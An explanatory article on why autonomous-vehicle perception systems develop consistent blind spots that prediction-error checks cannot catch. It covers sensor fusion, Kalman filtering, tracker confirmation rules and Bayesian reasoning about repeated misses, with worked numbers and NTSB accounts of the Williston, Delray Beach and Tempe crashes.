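# Systematic blind spots in predictive perception systems: why they go unnoticed and how they are tested for

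## How a machine builds a model of its surroundings

A perception system is the combination of sensors and software that a self-driving car or mobile robot uses to turn raw sensor data into a description of what is around it. The machine plans its actions on that description, which engineers call the world model. If a pedestrian on the road has no counterpart in the world model, the planning software has nothing to brake for. A systematic blind spot is a kind of object that a perception system consistently fails to detect in given conditions: one type of trailer seen side-on at dusk, say. (The term does not refer here to the strip of road that a car's mirrors fail to cover.)

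A thermostat can read the temperature directly from its sensor, but no sensor on a car outputs "pedestrian, twelve metres away, walking left". Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that a self-driving car has to construct its model by running camera and lidar data through machine-learned software, which learned from examples and has no set of rules that an engineer could read through and check. Jha, Rushby and Shankar, in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2020), describe the result as something like an annotated map. It shows the layout of the nearby roads and lanes, and lists the location, size, velocity, type and presumed intent of each detected object. It may also include an occupancy grid, which divides the ground into squares and gives the probability that each one is occupied.

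Cars with a human driver also have perception systems. In a driver-assistance system, the human drives, or is at least supposed to watch the road, and the software warns the driver or intervenes, for example with automatic emergency braking. An autonomous system makes the driving decisions itself. If the software misses an object, an attentive driver can still see it and brake, but a car with nobody at the wheel has only its world model and any separate backup its makers have fitted.

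### From sensor to world model

Cameras, lidar and radar do most of the sensing, and each measures something different. A camera records a two-dimensional image with colour and fine detail, so it can tell a red light from a green one, but a single camera does not measure distance. Software has to infer distance from learned patterns in how things look. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives a three-dimensional cloud of points, one for each spot where a pulse hit a surface. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed along the line of sight, because a moving target shifts the frequency of the echo. In *All You Need for Object Detection*, Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) rate radar highly for use in darkness, rain and fog, but poorly for distinguishing the shapes of objects.

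*A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process by which a full-size driverless race car turns these measurements into "car ahead, 60 metres, stationary". The car carried seven cameras, three lidars and four radars at a competition in Abu Dhabi in 2025. A racetrack is an easy setting in one respect, since nearly everything worth detecting is another race car, but the stages are much the same as in a road vehicle.

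The first step is detection. A neural network takes the camera images and returns a rectangle for each car it finds: the pixel coordinates of one corner, a width and a height. Another network takes the merged lidar scans and returns three-dimensional boxes, each with a position, a size and a heading. To teach these detectors what a race car looks like, the team started from networks trained on ordinary road data. They then trained the camera network further on online videos of open-wheel racing and nearly 600 hand-labelled images, and the lidar network on nearly 25,000 hand-labelled scans. Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its output matches the human labels. Jha and colleagues write that the developers then hope live data will go as well. For radar, the car uses a short program instead of a trained network. The program discards weak echoes and everything outside the track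 boundaries, then groups the remaining points by position and speed.

Sensor fusion combines the data that different sensors produce about the same object. The software projects lidar points into the camera image, keeps those that land inside the box around the car, and takes their most common distance as the distance to the car. Radar points that fit the same box add the car's speed. The software discards lidar points that fall inside no box from either network. Engineers call this late fusion because it happens after each sensor's data has gone through its own detector. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, contrasts it with early fusion, which combines raw or lightly processed data before detection.

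The tracker then matches each fused detection to the nearest object already on its list and uses it to correct that object's position and velocity. A detection that matches nothing starts a new entry, which counts as a tracked object only after a minimum number of corrections, typically three to five. This keeps stray false detections from reaching the planner. If an entry goes long enough without a correction, the tracker deletes it. The planner receives the remaining list, which is the system's model of the other cars around it. Other pipelines order the steps differently, such as the one Jha and colleagues outline, in which tracking comes before fusion.

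To see roughly what each sensor contributes, Malvezzi and colleagues left out one at a time on a 315-second chase of another car. Without radar, the error in the rival's estimated speed rose from 0.77 to 1.43 metres per second. Without lidar, the error in its position along the track rose from 1.40 to 1.72 metres. Without cameras, the greatest distance at which the system tracked the rival fell from 96 to 73 metres. Position error along the track also fell without cameras, to 1.17 metres, because the system no longer followed the rival out to distances where lidar detects nothing and the other sensors' estimates are rough. One chase is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the direction of the changes fits what each sensor physically measures.

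### Interpreting each frame or predicting it

Detectors of this kind work bottom-up, interpreting each new frame afresh, from pixels to objects. Jha and colleagues object that this is reasoning backwards, from effects to causes, and that many arrangements of the world can produce the same image. It also discards what the system worked out a moment earlier. In their example, a bottom-up lane finder searches every image from scratch for painted lines and may find none where the paint is scuffed. Alternatively, the software can project the lanes in the world model forward to the present moment, start the search where the lines should be, and send back only the difference between the expected and the found position.

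In predictive processing, a perception system uses its world model to predict what the sensors should report, then corrects the model by the difference, called the prediction error. An error large enough to signal that the sensing, the model or the world has departed from what was expected counts as surprise, and Jha and colleagues base a two-level safety design on it. Prediction error can also settle doubts about what an object is. A bicycle mostly moves with the traffic and a pedestrian mostly moves across it, so if the model holds both possibilities, the next frame or two will fit one of them better.

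The system could predict either pixels or a list of the objects the detector will report. Jha and colleagues leave the choice to experiment but lean towards something close to the object list. I think this choice matters more than it may first seem.

When a system uses an object list, it compares its model with the detector's interpretation of the sensor data, so an object that the detector never reports can be missing from both.

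### One correction in numbers

The Kalman filter is a simple working version of this loop, and the race car's tracker uses a variant of it. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, by Welch and Bishop, dates the filter to a 1960 paper by R. E. Kalman. Suppose the world model puts the car ahead at 40.0 metres, with the gap closing at 5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the predicted gap is 39.5 metres, but the detector measures 38.5 metres. The prediction error is −1.0 metre, and the tracker must then determine how much of that error to use in correcting its estimate.

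That depends on how uncertain each figure is. Let P be the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R the variance of the measurement. The weight on the measurement is

K = P / (P + R)

and the new estimate is the prediction plus K times the prediction error. With a typical error of 0.5 metres for the prediction and 1.0 metre for the measurement, K = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The prediction gets a weight of 0.8, the measurement 0.2, and the new estimate is 39.3 metres. Its typical error is about 0.45 metres, slightly better than that of either ingredient, and the next prediction starts from there.

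Now suppose the engineers have been too optimistic about the prediction and put its typical error at 0.1 metres. K drops to about 0.01, and the same report moves the estimate by one centimetre. This does no harm while the car ahead holds its speed. But say it has braked, so that the gap is really closing at 7 metres per second while the model still assumes 5. Every frame then adds 0.2 metres of error. With K fixed at 0.2 and perfect measurements, the estimate is about 0.7 metres out after one second and never gets worse than 0.8. With K at 0.01 it is 1.9 metres out after one second, on its way to nearly 20, and the model shows more room than there is. (This toy filter corrects only the distance. A real tracker corrects the speed as well, which shortens the lag, but a tiny weight slows that correction too.)

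*Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in terms of precision, the inverse of variance. A very precise prior belief hardly moves in response to an error that would shift a vaguer one a long way. This is useful when the error is just noise, but harmful when it is real. *Kalman Filter Properties* (Gustafsson and Hendeby) lists remedies for practitioners, including watching for divergence and raising the assumed noise to allow for flaws in the model.

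The race car's tracker can correct a bad prediction quickly. It assumes that any newly detected car is moving at the race car's own speed, which is badly wrong if the other car has broken down on the track. In one test by Malvezzi and colleagues, the race car approached a stationary car at nearly 60 metres per second and first detected it about 80 metres ahead. The team had set the initial uncertainty high, so the tracker relied mostly on the measurements. Its estimate of the other car's speed fell to 6.6 metres per second after 150 milliseconds and was close to zero after 350, with one second left before impact. In another test, a rival braked abruptly during an overtaking manoeuvre, and the speed estimate was wrong by up to 5 metres per second and took about 1.75 seconds to recover. Giving the prediction too much weight causes this kind of lag, but sparse measurements could also cause it.

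### From brains to vehicles

Predictive processing began as a theory of brains. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who treated perception as a kind of inference, similar to testing a hypothesis. In 1999 the neuroscientists Rao and Ballard gave the idea a specific form, predictive coding, in which higher levels of the visual system send predictions down and lower levels send the errors back up. From 2013 on, the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy developed it into a broad account of the mind, and "predictive processing" is Clark's umbrella term. Engström and colleagues apply it to a driver following another car at a steady distance. The driver predicts that the image of the car ahead will not grow. If it does, the driver can revise the prediction or brake until the growth stops. Whether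 brains work this way does not settle how to build a car, and Jha and colleagues base their own case on engineering.

Most deployed systems use parts of this scheme. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes today's perception software as mainly a one-way cascade of detection, tracking and motion prediction, as in the widely used platforms Autoware and Apollo. The tracking stage often uses Kalman filters, which predict and correct, but only after the detector has run. In the full scheme, the prediction would also guide how the detector processes the next image. Some companies, including Wayve and NVIDIA, are moving towards end-to-end systems, which map sensor data directly to a driving plan. These systems can also have blind spots, which are harder to find without an explicit list of objects.

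### Misses, blind spots and ground truth

If the car ahead is within sensor range and the detector does not report it, that is a miss, or false negative. Reporting the car but labeling it as a van is a different kind of error. Failing to report a car hidden behind a truck is another, because no sensor on the vehicle could have measured it.

A local fault affects only a few frames or one place. For example, if a reflection dazzles the camera and the detector misses the car ahead for a fifth of a second, the tracker predicts the car's position until the detector reports it again. With a blind spot, the detector misses a certain kind of object in frame after frame, so the tracker never starts a track and has nothing to predict from. Jha and colleagues call such consistent errors systemic, a somewhat wider term that also covers, for instance, a sensor that places everything ten feet too far to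 the left.

Confidence is the number a system attaches to its output, such as 0.9 for "car", or the probability it assigns to its world model. The system computes confidence from its own data and training, so confidence can be high when the output is wrong.

Counting misses therefore requires ground truth, which is knowledge of what was really present that comes from a source other than the system under test. Malvezzi and colleagues had unusually good ground truth because the racing teams shared their cars' own position records after each session. On public roads, developers don't get such records for every car, pedestrian and fallen ladder, so they mostly rely on people to label recorded images and scans, and these people can also overlook things.

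## Why a consistent miss causes no alarm

Jha and colleagues imagine a perception system that is blind to red cars. Suppose a red car has stopped in the lane ahead. The camera records it like any other car, but the detector outputs no box for it, so the tracker starts no track and the world model shows an empty lane. From that model, the system predicts that the lane will contain no car in the next frame. When that frame arrives, the detector again outputs no box for the car, so the prediction error is zero. Nothing in this loop can raise an alarm, so the miss continues until the vehicle hits the red car or something other than the detector reveals it.

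Red stands here for any feature that a detector handles badly. Jha and colleagues propose a safety argument in which small prediction errors show that the model is accurate enough to use for planning, and they name this kind of blindness as the main hazard to that claim. Their slides for a 2022 talk state that the claim holds only if mistakes in interpreting sensor data are independent, rare and localized. Failures to detect red cars might be rare, but a detector that misses a red car in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so the mistakes are probably not independent. Jha and colleagues say that developers must rule out such faults before release.

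Comparing pixels would at least have revealed a red patch where the model predicted grey road. According to the slides, however, pixels are too low a level for prediction because details like colour don't matter for driving.

### When no report counts as evidence

The loop requires both a detector that misses a kind of object and a model that treats the lack of a report as evidence that nothing is there. Removing either one reduces the danger. If the model did not treat an empty report as evidence, it would mark the lane as unknown and the car could slow down. An empty report would be excellent evidence of an empty lane if the detector found every kind of object.

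A car can't give up this inference, because it could then never establish that a road is clear or delete the track of a car that has turned off the road. Many trackers build the inference in explicitly. On the test vessel for autonomous water taxis described in *Solgenia* (2025), the tracker gives every track a probability that the object exists, and updates it even when no measurement matches the track. Simpler trackers keep only a list of objects, without probabilities, but the effect is much the same if the planner treats any space without a listed object as free.

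The strength of the evidence depends on where the miss arises. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) distinguishes cases in which the sensor provides no information about an object from cases in which the detection algorithm fails to use the information it has. The red car is an example of the second. A lidar pulse that returns from a wall 50 metres away is physical evidence that nothing solid blocked its path. But a detector's empty report is evidence that a space is empty only to the extent that the detector would have reported an object if one were there.

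### Five frames without a detection

Some arithmetic shows how far wrong the inference can go. Suppose the odds that an object is ahead are even. The detector reports an object that is present in 90% of frames, and reports one that is not there in 1% of frames. (These are illustrative figures, not measurements.) Now a frame arrives with no report. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(no report, if an object is there) / P(no report, if the road is empty)

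which gives 1 × 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10. One empty frame has cut the odds to roughly 1 in 10. If a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no likelier, each further frame multiplies the odds by the same factor. After five frames they are

(0.10 / 0.99)⁵ ≈ 0.0000105, or about 1 in 95,000.

Next, suppose that 1% of objects belong to a kind that the detector never reports, while the other 99% behave as before. The overall detection rate has barely moved, from 90% to 89.1%. But there are now two ways to get five empty frames with an object ahead. Either the object is of the undetectable kind, in which case empty frames are certain, or it is an ordinary object that the detector happened to miss five times:

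0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.10⁵ = 0.01 + 0.0000099 ≈ 0.01001

The probability of five empty frames on an empty road is 0.99⁵, and dividing by it gives odds of about 0.0105, or 1 to 95. The system that treats misses as independent is overconfident by a factor of a thousand.

| Frames with no report | Odds of an object if misses are independent | Odds of an object if 1% are never detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 9 |
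| 2 | 1 in 98 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 | 1 in 970 | 1 in 88 |
| 5 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 90 |

Further frames keep shrinking the middle column because each one multiplies the whole figure by about a tenth. In the right-hand column they shrink only the share that comes from ordinary objects. After five frames, that share is about 0.00001 against 0.01 for the undetectable kind, so if anything is still out there, it is almost certainly something the detector can't find. A sixth empty frame says nothing about that case. (The slight rise between five and ten frames comes from a simplification. An empty road produces a false alarm now and then, while the calculation allows none when an undetectable object is present. Allow them there too and the figure settles at 1 in 100.)

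Starting at even odds is pessimistic for most roads. With starting odds of 1 in 1,000, the results after five frames would be about 1 in 95 million and 1 in 95,000, still a factor of a thousand apart.

Working trackers do a version of this sum. Zetterqvist, Gustafsson and Hendeby (2026), in *Bernoulli Filtering for Multi-Sensor Tracking with Thresholded Measurements*, study a filter that tracks one object that may or may not exist. If q is the probability that it exists and d the probability that the sensor detects it, then after an empty report

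new q = (1 − d) q / (1 − d q)

With q = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the result is 0.091, or odds of 1 to 10. The false-alarm rate drops out because this filter allows for false alarms whether or not the object is there. Between frames, the filter also adds a small probability that a new object has appeared. With the paper's settings (1% for a new object appearing, 90% for an existing one staying) and a single sensor that reports nothing, q levels off at about 1 in 900, so a real tracker may never reach 1 in 95,000. However, that floor depends on how often the engineers expect objects to arrive, not on how many kinds of object the detector misses.

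Zetterqvist and colleagues describe a fixed detection probability as common practice. In their simulation, four directional sensors faced outwards from one point, so usually only some of them could detect the target. When the filter's settings assigned a high detection probability nearly everywhere, the empty reports from the other sensors counted as evidence that the target was absent, and the filter sometimes dropped a target that was there. Averaged over 50 simulated runs, a filter whose detection probability varied with the expected signal strength had a tracking error 53.9% lower than one with a fixed probability of 0.9. A third filter, which estimated the detection rate as it ran, had an error between those two.

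The fix works because physics provides a formula for when a radio signal is too weak to detect. Nobody has such a formula for a learned detector's blind spots. Estimating the rate during operation doesn't help much either, because an object the detector never reports provides almost no data for the estimate.

*UniSaT* (2024), which deals with robots that search for and track objects, notes that designers often assume detections are independent of each other. Multiplying the evidence from several sensors needs a similar assumption, that a miss by one sensor doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Motro and Ghosh consider independence over time unrealistic for complex detectors that run many times a second, because nearly identical inputs tend to produce the same mistake. In their tracker, each object has a hidden yes-or-no property, "detectable", and an object without it produces no reports.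 Adding this property is essentially the step from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one.

### How a tracker can strengthen the loop

Rules that keep false detections out of the world model, like the race car's minimum of three to five corrections, can also keep out a real object that the detector reports only occasionally. Suppose another tracker requires detections in three consecutive frames. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and frames are independent, the probability of false alarms in any given three consecutive frames is one in a million, so the rule excludes almost all false alarms. Suppose the detector also reports a real object in one frame out of ten. Over 50 frames, or five seconds at ten frames per second, it will almost certainly report the object at least once, but the probability of three reports in a row is only about 4%, so the rule turns the detector's weakness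 into something close to a blind spot.

Score thresholds can do the same thing. Many trackers ignore boxes whose confidence score falls below a cut-off. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, object that this discards boxes around real people who score low because they are partly hidden. Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, names their method as one of two that sped up progress in the field from 2022.

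ByteTrack sorts the detections in each frame into strong and weak, with a default cut-off of 0.6. It predicts each tracked object's current position and matches the strong detections to those predictions. It then matches weak detections to the remaining tracks if their boxes overlap enough. Any weak detections left over are treated as background and deleted. Only strong detections can start a new track.

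This works well on average. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an older tracker, SORT, on videos of pedestrians. The score on MOTA, a standard measure that subtracts misses, false detections and identity mix-ups from a perfect 100, rose from 74.6 to 76.6, and the number of identity mix-ups fell from 291 to 159. But the tracker keeps a weak detection only if it matches a prediction, and it makes predictions only for people already on its list. If a pedestrian who isn't on the list produces detections that score 0.4, the tracker deletes them in every frame for as long as the score stays there, even though the same detections would be enough to continue an existing track.

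Gating is a related rule. The tracker draws a region, the gate, around each predicted position, and a report from outside the gate can't update that track. The tracker in *Solgenia* uses reports that match no existing track to start new tracks with a low initial probability of existence, so it can still pick up an unexpected object. A tracker that discarded these reports would lose evidence that could contradict its model.

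Predictions can also determine where the system looks, as when a lane finder starts its search where the model predicts the lines will be. Motro and Ghosh tried something similar with a vehicle tracker, which ran its detector on only a third of the surrounding area in each frame, chosen by a rough estimate of where detection mattered most. This more than doubled the detector's speed and lowered the MOTA score only from 74.7 to 72.4. An average like that doesn't show whether the extra errors fell on the objects that were already hardest to find. A careful design would set the detection probability to zero wherever the detector didn't run, so that the tracker doesn't treat unchecked areas as areas where the detector found nothing.

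### How a detector acquires a blind spot

A detector learns from labelled examples, so it is likely to have trouble with objects missing from them. KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings that researchers often use for training and testing, does not include large vehicles in its vehicle class. Motro and Ghosh trained a lidar detector on it, so they gave every vehicle the detector found a length of four metres. Training on that class never rewards a network for putting a box around a lorry. The network may still report some lorries because they resemble cars, but the training gives no reason to expect this.

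Annotators can miss objects even when they belong to a labelled class. In one KITTI scene, Motro and Ghosh found that the detector's apparent false positive was a real vehicle that the annotators had left out. Training treats an unlabelled car as background, so the network is penalized for detecting it. One missing label among thousands has little effect, but if annotators consistently skip a certain kind of object, the network learns to skip it too. When an existing detector does the labelling, a new network trained on those labels can learn to miss the same objects.

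A network can also stay poor at recognising rare objects because training reduces a loss, a number that combines the network's errors over all examples. Suppose one labelled object in a thousand is a recumbent bicycle, on which the rider leans back close to the ground. The network gives the correct label a score of 0.01 for recumbents and 0.90 for everything else. Under a common choice of loss, each object contributes minus the natural logarithm of its correct label's score. Raising the score for all recumbents to 0.90 would lower the average loss by about 0.0045, while raising the score for everything else from 0.900 to 0.905 would lower it by about 0.0055. A tiny improvement on ordinary objects would therefore reduce the loss more than fixing the blind spot.

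Training doesn't always neglect rare objects. Each badly wrong example has a large effect on the network's weights, and developers can make rare kinds count for more in the loss if they know about them and have labelled examples. But a large network may memorize a handful of examples without learning to find new ones. Small or distant objects, like rare ones, contribute little to a loss that adds up errors over pixels or regions of the image, because they occupy so few of them.

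Some detectors reject candidate regions early to save time. Motro and Ghosh's lidar detector checks many overlapping regions, starting with a quick, crude classifier that rejects 99.8% of the regions without a vehicle but also 14% of those with one. The more accurate second stage never receives the rejected regions. Neighbouring regions or later frames would often make up for the lost 14% if the losses were random, but there would be a blind spot if they came mostly from one kind of vehicle.

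Low contrast weakens the data before the software processes it. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five camera-based detectors on stop signs in simulated driving and checked the findings qualitatively against recordings from a test vehicle. Poor light, as in fog or when the sun was low, harmed detection most. Performance also dropped with distance, and when bad weather was combined with a partly covered sign. All five detectors were trained on the same public collection of photographs, so any gaps in it could affect all of them. Lidar has a similar problem, because black surfaces absorb much of the laser light.

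A network can also come to rely on an object's surroundings. Jha and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describe detection as very sophisticated curve fitting, in which the detector links patterns of pixels to labels without any understanding of the world. If nearly every lorry in the training images appears from behind with road beneath it, the road and the rear doors both help to predict the label. A lorry across the road, like the one in the fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, offers neither cue in its usual form. It is hard to tell from a single miss whether the background caused it, because unusual views also tend to be rare in the training data.

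More training examples would help with many of these problems, but Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, argue that adding examples can never remove every miss. They say a cyclist is defined by riding something and propelling it by their own effort, not by appearance, so some unusual vehicle will always fit the definition but look like nothing in the training set. The argument seems right, but it doesn't show how common such cases are, and it concerns only classification. A system could fail to recognize a strange cycle as a cycle and still detect an obstacle to avoid.

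### Why later frames correct a local fault

When a fault is local, the tracker can use earlier detections. Motro and Ghosh show a KITTI recording in which the detector picks up a distant black car for some time, misses it for three frames, and then detects it again. Suppose the tracker gave the car a 0.999 probability of existing and the detector normally misses 5% of the time. Treating the three misses as independent would cut the probability to 0.11. With the "detectable" property and the assumption that such lapses are short, the probability would fall only to 0.875, so the tracker would be more likely to recognize the returning car as the same one.

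In Motro and Ghosh's tests on ten KITTI scenes, the property raised the MOTA score only slightly, from 73.4 to 74.7 with their own detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a stronger one. It does not help with an object that never gets onto the list. Motro and Ghosh write that a tracker cannot "fix" a miss and can only handle tracked objects correctly while the detector is missing them.

Other ways of bridging gaps also work only for objects the system has already tracked. ByteTrack keeps a lost track for 30 frames in case the object reappears. *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023), which follows ground vehicles from the air, keeps predicting the position of a vanished target for a set time before deleting it. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) uses a sensor that registers changes in brightness to recover objects that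 the ordinary detector finds in some frames and misses in others, but only if the system was already tracking them. This recovery can also carry a false detection into later frames.

Common measures of tracking quality obscure the difference between a consistent miss and scattered ones. MOTA, in the form Adžemović gives, adds up the misses over all frames. One cyclist missed for a hundred frames therefore counts the same as a hundred cyclists missed for one frame each, although the single cyclist is in far more danger. Testers can treat the two cases differently. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) would let them ignore a single missed frame in the middle of a track if they can show that it made no difference to the driving task.

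Later frames also have to come soon enough to correct a miss. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car at 48 kilometres per hour, assuming a one-second reaction time, needs about 26 metres to stop comfortably on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet. If the detector first reports a stop sign at 40 metres, the car has room to stop comfortably only if the road is dry.

People in the car may not notice a miss either. According to *Failing to Learn* (2017), misses greatly outnumbered false detections in the best detectors of the time, but test drivers could flag false detections more easily because the car often stopped or swerved for an object that wasn't there. A car that misses a pedestrian on the pavement usually drives on as it would have if it had detected them, so the driver sees nothing to flag.

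## What crash investigations found

When a car's software misses an object and nobody on board notices, a crash may be the first sign of the miss. Even then, the car's records contain no entry for the object, because the software logs only what it detects. Investigators have to infer the miss from other evidence, such as wreckage that shows a truck was in the lane and data that show the car held its speed.

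Two US agencies produced most of the public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents, names a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it does not assign fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and looks for defects across fleets, which can lead to a recall. The NTSB examines why a crash happened, not only why a detector missed an object, and its findings often concern drivers more than software.

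### Williston, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east at 74 miles per hour (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the truck's semitrailer and went underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance package that keeps the car in its lane, holds a set speed and slows down behind slower vehicles. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

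Investigators obtained 53 recorded variables from the car. According to them, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds, or about three kilometres at that speed. For most of that stretch this was presumably correct, since a witness driving behind the truck described no other traffic in the area. Then the truck turned into the car's lane, and the cruise control still detected no vehicle.

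The car did not brake. Its forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and its automatic emergency braking were both on, but neither activated. NTSB found no record that the car's software had identified the truck, and concluded that it had not detected the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object.

The driver did not react either. His last input was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel.

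### A bright sky or a design limit

Tesla said in a blog post on 30 June 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, added on Twitter that the radar filters out anything that looks like an overhead road sign, so that the car doesn't brake for no reason.

NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It observed that carmakers had designed the emergency braking systems of that period to prevent rear-end collisions, not to work reliably in other kinds, such as when one vehicle crosses another's path.

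Tesla's explanation implies that the car might well have braked if the same trailer had been against dark trees. According to NHTSA's finding, drivers could not rely on emergency braking for a crossing truck of any colour. Both could be true, since poor contrast could explain why the camera software did not report the trailer, and the design limit could explain why no backup system braked.

It is unclear from the record how much the sky contributed to the crash. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and the witness said that glare was not a problem, so glare probably did not blind the camera. Tesla's explanation, however, was low contrast between the trailer and the sky. The side of the trailer that the car hit faced roughly west, towards the sun, and a sunlit white surface can look much like pale sky. Checking this would require the camera's images from the last few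 seconds before the crash, but the images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

Several different faults could explain why the car did not detect the truck. The camera's detector may have output no bounding box, or a weak one that later software discarded. Or the radar may have received a strong echo from the trailer that the software treated as a road sign, as Musk's remark suggests. Any of these faults could produce the same log entry, showing no vehicle ahead. Investigators also could not read the log on their own because the car had no standard event data recorder. They relied on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the data.

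The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver stay disengaged for so long. These findings reasonably explain a crash in a car whose driver was supposed to be watching the road, but they don't explain why the perception system missed a semitrailer in clear daylight.

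### Delray Beach, Florida, 2019

A similar crash happened nearly three years later in Delray Beach. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was traveling at 69 mph (111 km/h) with Autopilot engaged when a truck pulled out of a farm's driveway and crossed the highway at about 11 mph (18 km/h). The car hit the side of the semitrailer, passed underneath and lost its roof. The driver died. The NTSB's official account is *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, dated January 2020.

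This crash happened 27 minutes before sunrise, so the trailer was not hidden against a bright sky. The 2015 Model S used a camera system from the supplier Mobileye and the 2018 Model 3 ran Tesla's own software, so a quirk of one neural network can't easily explain both crashes. In both cases, a trailer was side-on across the lane with roughly a metre of open space beneath it. This suggests that the direction the trailer was facing mattered more than the sky, though it doesn't prove that Tesla was wrong about Williston.

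Tesla told the NTSB that the car's vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as an object or threat, and that the camera's detections never matched the radar's. Emergency braking required a match so that a stray radar echo from a bridge wouldn't stop a car on a highway. But this requirement also meant that emergency braking wouldn't activate if either sensor missed an obstacle.

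"Not consistently" means the camera software may have detected the truck in some frames and lost it in others. A tracker that needs several detections in a row can then miss the truck completely. The published account has no information on whether Tesla's tracker had such a rule.

There was little time for a second chance. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, so about 12.8 metres of truck had already crossed the car's path. At 11 miles per hour, or 4.9 metres per second, that takes about 2.6 seconds. The car was then some 80 metres away. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared needs

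30.8² / (2 × 8) ≈ 59 metres

to stop from 69 miles per hour. That leaves 21 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, in which to detect the truck, confirm it and apply the brakes. (The truck was probably still picking up speed, which would allow somewhat more time. Earlier braking would also have been possible, because the truck had to cross a turn lane and a bicycle lane first.)

Even perfect detection might not have prevented the crash. Tesla told investigators that it had not designed the collision warning or the emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. According to the NTSB, this was normal. Carmakers designed and tested such systems for vehicles travelling along the same path, and NHTSA tested collision warnings at speeds up to 45 miles per hour.

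Trucks regularly crossed that road. Security officers at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles went in or out each day, and 34 side roads and driveways joined the highway within five miles. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot on limited-access highways without cross traffic, but the software let them turn it on wherever the lane markings were adequate. Tesla maintained that an attentive driver could use Autopilot safely on such roads. The driver in this crash had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before impact, and the system detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds.

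The NTSB again named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also blamed Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to the conditions it was built for, and NHTSA for having no way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

### An overturned truck in Taiwan, 2020

Much less public evidence exists for a crash on 1 June 2020, when a Tesla Model 3 drove into a truck lying on its side across a motorway near Chiayi, Taiwan. Roadside camera footage shows the car approaching the truck's pale roof in daylight, with little sign of slowing until just before impact. Nobody was seriously injured. The driver reportedly told police that Autopilot was on. The evidence is mainly the footage and press reports of the driver's account, without the kind of vehicle data that the NTSB obtained in Florida.

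The footage of the crash can't show whether the detector output nothing or a rule made the car ignore the object. People often cite the crash as an example of a blind spot because few training images can show a truck's roof at road level, and later frames evidently did not correct the error in time. But many cruise-control systems of the time also discarded stationary radar echoes at motorway speeds, because most of these come from signs, bridges and barriers.

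### Two objects that the software did detect

A car can also hit something it has already detected. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The vehicle had cameras, radar and lidar. The NTSB found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which would have been ample time to stop.

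The software classified the woman as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's lane.

Some illustrative numbers show why the history mattered. Suppose each measurement of a person's position is typically off by 0.3 metres, and a new one arrives every tenth of a second. With only two measurements, the typical error in the person's estimated speed is

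0.3 × √2 / 0.1 ≈ 4.2 metres per second

which is three times walking pace and therefore useless. A line fitted through eleven measurements, covering one full second, has a typical error of about 0.29 metres per second. That is good enough to tell a person who is walking into the lane from one who is standing beside it. A tracker that keeps starting again never gets there.

The system recognised that a collision was coming about 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response to suppress false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was in control. The safety operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. It also found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing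 away from a crosswalk.

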